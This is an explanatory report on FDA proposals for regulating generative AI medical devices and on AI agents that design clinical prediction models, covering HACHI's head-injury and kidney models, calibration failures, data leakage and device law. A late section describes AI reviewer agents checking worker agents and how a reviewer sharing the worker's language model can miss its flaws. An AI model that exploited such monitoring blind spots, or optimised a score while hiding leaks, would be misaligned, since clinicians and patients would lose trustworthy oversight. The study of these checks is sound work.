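The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the commenters included patients, care providers and device companies.

The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is close to how the FDA describes its own aims. The Chamber, the largest American business federation, also supports the two axes in principle. It wants the grid to inform evidence and risk management without becoming a de facto new classification system.

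Researchers and patient advocates who spoke to MedTech Dive wanted more oversight than the paper proposes. Owens welcomed its attention to monitoring, where she thinks standards are too loose, and considers general chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants closer oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA's approach applies only to functions that meet the legal definition of a device, so it would not cover most of these products or protect many people who ask AI systems about symptoms.

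Device makers have resisted new requirements before. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the trade group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative products, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency's pathways needed updating. In an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements after release and preferred existing quality rules, according to Healthcare Dive. If that remains the industry's position, makers may welcome lighter testing before release but oppose the monitoring meant to make up for it.

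### Legal authority and the idea of licensing AI

Lenz thinks the FDA's proposals for testing before release fit existing law, but that its monitoring proposals may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly require changes to statute. If the FDA relaxed its demands before release under current law and then found that it could not compel monitoring, patients would face more uncertainty without the monitoring meant to offset it.

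Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over software that does a doctor's work and expect confusion between regulators. AI prescribing in Utah raises the same question.

Some scholars would resolve this by licensing AI itself, through training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA summarises two studies as finding generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. According to Innolitics, the articles the FDA cites include one by Patel and Blumenthal and one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, both published in 2026. The FDA's proposal includes the examination and the supervised practice but keeps the structure of device law, in which a company proves that one product is safe for one intended use.

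Licensing has an advantage for a system that can answer almost any medical question, because no maker can test an intended use that covers every question. A licence could start with a narrow scope and widen with experience, and a board could suspend it. Supervised practice would also give clinicians a defined role in the system's early use, and results would determine when the supervision ends.

The analogy between licensing software and licensing doctors fails in several places, though. A doctor who passes an examination has years of training and a career to lose, while a software licence would have to bind a company. A supplier can also replace a model in an afternoon, so the licence would have to lapse with each significant change, and re-evaluation every few years, as for people, would be far too slow. A model's bad habit affects everyone who uses it at the same time, although a correction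 also reaches everyone at once, which no medical board can achieve with doctors. Most of these problems have solutions, but they look a lot like the FDA's monitoring and change control. Licensing would mainly add permission to practise broadly, and the evidence for granting that is still thin.

### What the FDA does next

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", and that the agency will probably issue both a broad document and narrower ones on particular topics. In early November the agency was still planning its policy. Covington warns that formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy case by case, authorising the first change control plans as early as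 2020.

The first cases for generative devices may well involve radiologists. In 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. The designation speeds up development and review but does not authorise sale. Both products rely on a radiologist to review every draft and catch the model's mistakes.

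Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so many other companies are focusing on administrative tools and other functions that don't trigger device rules while they wait.

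## AI agents that design clinical prediction models

The FDA's proposal covers AI agents that act on patients. Agents can also do much of the work that comes before a device exists, such as choosing input variables, writing code and comparing models. When an AI does this work with little human direction, the process is called autonomous design.

### How HACHI works

*Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) introduces HACHI, a system for building clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome. An AI agent does the laborious work on clinical notes, and a clinical team reviews each round. The finished model is a short list of yes/no questions that a clinician could answer at the bedside. Like Epic's first sepsis model, it is a logistic regression, so each "yes" adds that question's weight to the patient's log-odds of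 the outcome.

The agent, a language model that can also run statistical software, finds the questions in four steps:

1. It reduces each note to key phrases and fits a simple model to see which phrases go with the outcome.
2. It uses those phrases and its general medical knowledge to propose yes/no questions, such as whether the patient has a history of smoking.
3. It reads every note and answers each proposed question.
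4. It fits a model with each candidate and keeps the question that predicts best on data set aside for tuning.

The agent goes through the list repeatedly, replacing a question whenever it finds a better one. The team then reviews the questions and weights, the agent's answers for individual patients, and the results on held-out test data. The team can rewrite the agent's instructions, change the data or alter the statistical method before the next round. Each review took one to two hours.

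### Four rounds on children's head injuries

An emergency paediatrician, a data analyst and three data scientists at the University of California, San Francisco used HACHI to predict which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. A CT scan can find the injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. The team started with data on 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who did not, from two emergency departments of the same children's hospital.

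| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, or 0.88 after cleaning the data | The agent relied on "brain bleed" and on whether a note mentioned a coma score | Questions must concern the patient, and children already diagnosed or scanned are removed |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | The direction of each weight must match clinical expectation |
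| 3 | 0.90 | AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and 0.71 at Mission Bay | Both campuses count equally in training |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay | The team stopped |

The first round shows most clearly what the clinicians added. Doctors typically learn of a brain bleed from the CT scan, so a model that uses a known bleed to decide who needs a scan is relying on the scan's result. The team found that half of the patients with bleeds had come from another hospital that had already diagnosed or scanned them. Other notes still contained scan results after the team had filtered the notes by time. Cleaning the data lowered the AUC, so an agent told only to maximise the AUC would have had no reason to clean it.

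HACHI's interface shows the team the wrongly predicted patients first. That saves time, but leaked information tends to produce correct predictions, so reviewers who read only the errors would probably have missed this leak. People who know when doctors learn each piece of information recognized it from the questions.

The fix in the second round relied less on human judgement because the language model supplied the expected direction of each weight. If those directions reflected a common medical misconception, the check would not catch it.

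The final model has five questions, with weights of 1.58 for loss of consciousness, 0.73 for altered mental status, 0.25 for headache, 0.08 for head trauma and −0.22 for a normal gait. A child who hit their head, was knocked out, is confused and can't walk normally, but has no headache, scores 2.39. A child who hit their head and has a headache, but wasn't knocked out, is alert and walks normally, scores 0.11. The first child's predicted odds of a brain injury are about ten times (e^2.28) the second's.

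### Three rounds on kidney injury

A second UCSF team, which included an anaesthetist, predicted acute kidney injury in the week after general surgery. It used notes written before the operation for 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not. Blood tests showed who had the injury, so nobody had to label the patients by hand.

The agent's first model had an AUC of 0.60. Under HACHI's default instructions, the agent had looked for patient characteristics, but the team pointed out that the type of surgery often matters more. With surgical factors included, the AUC rose to 0.70. The team then worried that clinicians might answer vague questions differently, so it asked for definitions with examples. "Tachycardia" was defined as a heart rate above 100 or palpitations, and the AUC reached 0.73.

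Feng and colleagues compared both final models with an established rule for each condition. They also built a model from risk factors listed in a single attempt by OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature.

| AUC | Brain injury | Kidney injury, 2016 to March 2024 | Kidney injury, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established rule | 0.75 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| Risk factors listed once by OpenEvidence | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
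| HACHI, first round | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, final round | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Feedback apparently improved predictions of kidney injury much more than predictions of brain injury, where the agent already beat both comparators without feedback. No comparison included an agent that ran for the same number of rounds without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from extra attempts. On the later kidney patients, the second-round model scored 0.77, slightly better than the final model, so the more precise wording did not clearly improve prediction, though it may make the questions easier to use.

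PECARN, the established rule for brain injury, may also work better than it did in this test, where its AUC was 0.75. It was designed to identify children at very low risk of a clinically important injury, but the UCSF team used it to predict a coded diagnosis. It was also meant for a doctor examining a child, but here a language model looked for its criteria in notes. At similar settings, HACHI's model caught 91% of brain injuries and cleared 81% of the other children, while PECARN caught 94% and cleared 56%. Many parents and doctors would not accept missing nine injuries in 100 to avoid some scans.

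The kidney model is too weak to guide care by itself. At a sensitivity of 92%, its specificity was 31%. If 100 of 1,000 surgical patients developed kidney injury, the model would flag 92 of those 100 and 621 of the 900 who did not.

Neither model is in use. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could answer the questions in practice, but the language model answered them for both the training and test patients, so the reported AUCs don't show how well the models would work with clinicians' answers. The patients also came from one academic centre, and the team that built each model also tested it.

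### Agents that work without clinicians

Automated machine learning, which is older than language models, tries many model types and settings within limits set by a person. An agent can go further by inventing features, writing new code and deciding how to test the resulting model.

AI agents that design clinical prediction models have improved quickly. In December 2025, *ReX-MLE* tested agents on 20 medical-imaging competitions, and most of their entries ranked at the very bottom compared with human experts. In a preliminary report from July 2026, *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues wrote that their own system, AMID, approached or matched strong human solutions on several of those tasks. On tabular data, *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* found that the best prediction models written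 by language models matched or beat the median human team on all four tasks.

Competitions reward a high score, and a clinical model needs other qualities too. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, gave four agents 15 clinical prediction tasks, mostly with instructions to maximise one measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk. They also measured calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens:

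calibration error = sum over risk groups of (share of patients in the group × |predicted risk − observed rate|)

Two of the agents, Codex and Autoresearch, each outscored a simple baseline model on 14 of the 15 tasks. But their average calibration errors were 0.086 and 0.075, compared with 0.027 for the baseline. Three-quarters of the gap in calibration error across all four agents came from runs in which an agent reported a patient's rank as a probability. A patient at higher risk than 60% of the others then appears to have a 60% risk, even if only 5% of all patients have the outcome. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would therefore treat most patients.

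On a task about diabetic patients who return to hospital, adding calibration to the stated objective cut the average calibration error from 0.172 to 0.016 without making the ranking worse. A better language model also helped. Codex's calibration error fell to 0.029 when it ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Qwen3.8 Flash, and its ranking score barely changed. Future agents may therefore need less detailed instructions, but a hospital could not tell from the ranking score whether a model is well calibrated.

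The agents also rarely checked whether their models worked equally well for different groups of patients. They broke down results by age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs, although the models always did worst on the oldest patients in the four tasks on deaths in intensive care.

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had clinicians direct a coding agent without a data scientist in between. One clinician wanted a model to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and warned that patients often get a chest drain after the diagnosis. A model could learn to spot the drain instead of the collapse, and would then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Given this warning, the agent found and programmed a way to train the model against the shortcut. The share of false alarms on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the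 16% expected if drains played no role. On drain-free images from a Japanese hospital, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

### Which decisions involve values

An agent can in principle take over every design decision. Some of these decisions can be settled with data, while others depend on which outcomes and whose interests matter most.

| Decision | What happened in these studies | Technical or a value judgement? |
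|---|---|---|
| Target | The UCSF teams chose it | A value judgement |
| Data | The UCSF team had already diagnosed children removed | Both, since excluding patients decides whom the model serves |
| Features | HACHI's agent proposed the questions | Mostly technical, unless a feature stands in for race or income |
| Type of model | Agents in Zhou and colleagues' study mostly chose sums of small decision trees | Technical |
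| Objective | Researchers told the agents what to maximise | A value judgement that looks technical |
| Threshold | The agent in Zhao and colleagues' study set a default | A value judgement |
| Tests | AMID's reviewer agents checked the data splits and scores | Running them is technical, but choosing patient groups and pass marks is not |

The threshold for the collapsed-lung model shows how a value judgement can go wrong. In the printed example of the agent's guidance for users, the default setting has about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity, so it favours fewer false alarms. The reason given, that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, supports the opposite setting. Running the code would not reveal this mistake, but a radiologist who read the guidance carefully would probably notice it.

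Weighting the two UCSF campuses equally is also a value judgement, though an easy one here because the AUC rose at Mission Bay and did not fall at Oakland. If it had fallen at Oakland, someone would have had to decide how much worse the model could become for one group of children to improve it for another.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

The choice of what a model predicts can decide who gets care, even when every later step is done well. The best-known example does not involve an agent. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated a high cost as a sign of high need.

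Cost is an imperfect stand-in for health need. Sicker patients generally need more care, and every insurer records costs, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker, and fewer qualified for help than their health justified. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about as well for both groups.

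Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. If a model predicts both costs exactly, a programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 will admit only the first patient. This is unfair, but an engineer or an agent would find no error in the model's predictions, and improving the accuracy of a less accurate model would only make the unfair result more reliable.

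An agent could repeat this mistake faster. If a hospital asks it to find patients who need extra support and supplies billing records, cost is the obvious column to predict. The agents in these studies mostly worked on targets that people had set, so there is little evidence on how well agents choose targets themselves. Zhao and colleagues' agent did influence some targets. When a clinician asked it to outline the pelvic bones, the data had labels only for the heads of the thigh bones, and the agent helped narrow the task to those. This was sensible for a measuring tool, but fitting the task to the available labels is also how cost came to replace illness as a measure of need.

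An agent could also help avoid the error, for example by listing alternative targets and showing which patients each would select. People would still have to choose the target, and the group choosing should include someone who can speak for the patients left out. Test scores cannot determine whether extra care should go to the patients who cost the most, those who are sickest, or those whom it would help most.

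### Who counts as the designer

Device law makes the manufacturer responsible for a device, whatever tools it used. This is simple to apply when a company runs the agent, but harder with a system like Zhao and colleagues', where a clinician describes a task in ordinary language and typically has a first working version in under 20 minutes. The clinician did not write the code, the supplier did not know what the agent would build, and the hospital may not know that the model exists.

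The hospital would be the model's maker if it used the model on its own patients. In the European Union, the model might also fall under the exemption from Article 14 for in-house devices. Agents could make in-house devices much more common.

It seems fairest to treat whoever approves the target, the threshold and the tests as the designer, and to hold the institution responsible for giving that person enough time and expert help, because a clinician who has never heard of calibration cannot be expected to ask for it. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only six clinicians. All six felt that the agent understood their goals, but three wanted extensive external testing before clinical use.

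### What quality-system rules require

ISO 13485 is the international standard for quality systems at companies that make medical devices, and the FDA has based its quality rule on it since February 2026. A maker must plan the design, record its inputs and outputs, hold reviews at planned stages, verify and validate the result, control changes and keep a file of all this. The reviews must include people from the functions involved and other specialists. Staff whose work affects quality must be competent, and the maker must validate the software it uses in its quality system.

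IMDRF's draft on the AI life cycle adds that makers should be able to trace training data and model versions, control those who supply and label data, and justify their choice of model. It recommends that trained professionals or others with suitable expertise clean the data.

These rules leave some questions about agents open. The maker might have to validate an agent as software, or vet the agent's company as a supplier, but neither category fits well because the agent makes design decisions that may differ each time. The standard does not specify how many of an agent's choices a person must review, or whether a second agent can act as a reviewer. The draft's sections on design, data and model building do not discuss agents as designers.

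The number of choices these agents make is a practical problem for human reviewers. If HACHI's agent tried 100 questions on 1,600 patients, it would produce 160,000 yes/no answers, and a clinician who checked each in ten seconds would need about 440 hours. The agent in Zhao and colleagues' system tries up to 30 changes to the code, records them all, and keeps only those that improve the score. That record is probably more complete than most human developers' notes, but few people would read it.

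A design review could instead concentrate on the value judgements and on anything that changes which patients are in the data. For the rest, reviewers could check a random sample and ask the agent to justify each choice it kept. "It scored best" is an adequate reason for choosing a type of model but a poor one for choosing a feature, because an unsuitable feature can also raise the score, as "brain bleed" did.

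### Leaks from the future and from the test

Information can also leak from later in a patient's stay. Zhou and colleagues checked 13 valid runs in which agents predicted sepsis hour by hour. They deleted the later part of each patient's record and ran the code again. Earlier alarms changed in three runs, so those models had been using information that a doctor would not yet have had. Software can run this test without supervision, and makers should probably use it on every model that gives warnings over time.

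Leakage of the test data itself is harder to avoid when an agent tries many versions of a model. Suppose 30 versions are equally good, and chance shifts the AUC of each by about 0.02 on a test with a few hundred patients. If the shifts are independent, the highest-scoring version will appear about 0.04 better than it is. With 1,000 versions, the difference would be about 0.065. Versions tested on the same patients have correlated errors, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

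Zhao and colleagues kept the test set away from the agent until it had finished. In HACHI, the agent tunes on separate data, but the team can see the test results before giving feedback. For example, the gap between the two campuses led directly to the equal weighting. Seeing the test results helped the team find the fault, but it may also have made the final figures slightly optimistic. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the project to hold back data from a final set of patients and allow one test on it.

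### Machine-made labels and synthetic patients

Agents can also produce labels for training data. The X-rays in the collapsed-lung project had no labels for chest drains, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset. The clinician approved, and the detector labelled the project's X-rays. It found every drain in its own test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. For wrist fractures, only 425 of about 8,000 training images had boxes around the fracture. The agent used its earlier model to draw boxes on others and kept the high-confidence boxes.

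Labeling training images with a model saves radiologists a great deal of work, and a few wrong labels do little harm if the test is sound. Labeling the test images this way is dangerous. If a detector misses a certain kind of fracture and also supplies the reference standard, the test will count those misses as correct. Test labels should therefore come from clinicians, biopsies or later clinical events.

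Synthetic patients, which a program generates to resemble real ones, can help with rare diseases and protect privacy. IMDRF's working group wants makers to document how they made such data, justify its use and preferably tag it when they create it. The group doubts whether synthetic data can replace human data in validation. A program trained on three patients with a rare disease can produce 3,000 more, but they will mostly repeat the features of the three. Even simple changes to real images need medical knowledge, since flipping a chest X-ray from left to right puts the heart on the wrong side.

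### When AI both builds and tests

In AMID, worker agents build models, and an independent reviewer agent checks the data splits, the score calculation and the format of the predictions, so workers can't approve their own evidence. Liu and colleagues designed this to keep misleading scores from guiding the search, and it should catch many procedural mistakes. But the reviewer checks only whether the work follows the task's rules, so it could approve a model for a task with a poorly chosen target, such as cost instead of illness.

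A reviewer built on the same language model as the worker may also miss the flaws that the worker tends to introduce. Suppose 10% of the worker's prediction models contain a serious flaw and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws in general. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the worker's, 2% of the prediction models would reach patients with a serious flaw. If the reviewer missed 60% of the flaws this worker tends to introduce, 6% would. Using a different company's language model for the reviewer might not fully remove the problem, as with language models that grade other models' answers.

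Makers could measure how well a reviewer catches flaws by having people plant known ones, such as a scan result in the notes or a target that disadvantages one group, and counting how many the reviewer finds. This takes expert time, but much less than having experts review every model.

### Devices that redesign themselves

When a device keeps learning after release, its design continues during use. IMDRF's working group warns about feedback loops, in which a biased output influences the data that the model learns from next. With a cost-based model, patients the programme rejects would receive less care, cost less the following year and score even lower. The group wants makers to reduce such loops as far as possible, control what data the device takes in, and verify each update before it takes effect.

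An agent could in principle watch for drift, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. A change plan approved in advance could set limits on these steps, but a plan written for retraining would not cover an agent that also adds features or picks a new prediction target. Those are new design decisions, and a person should make them before the device changes for any patient.
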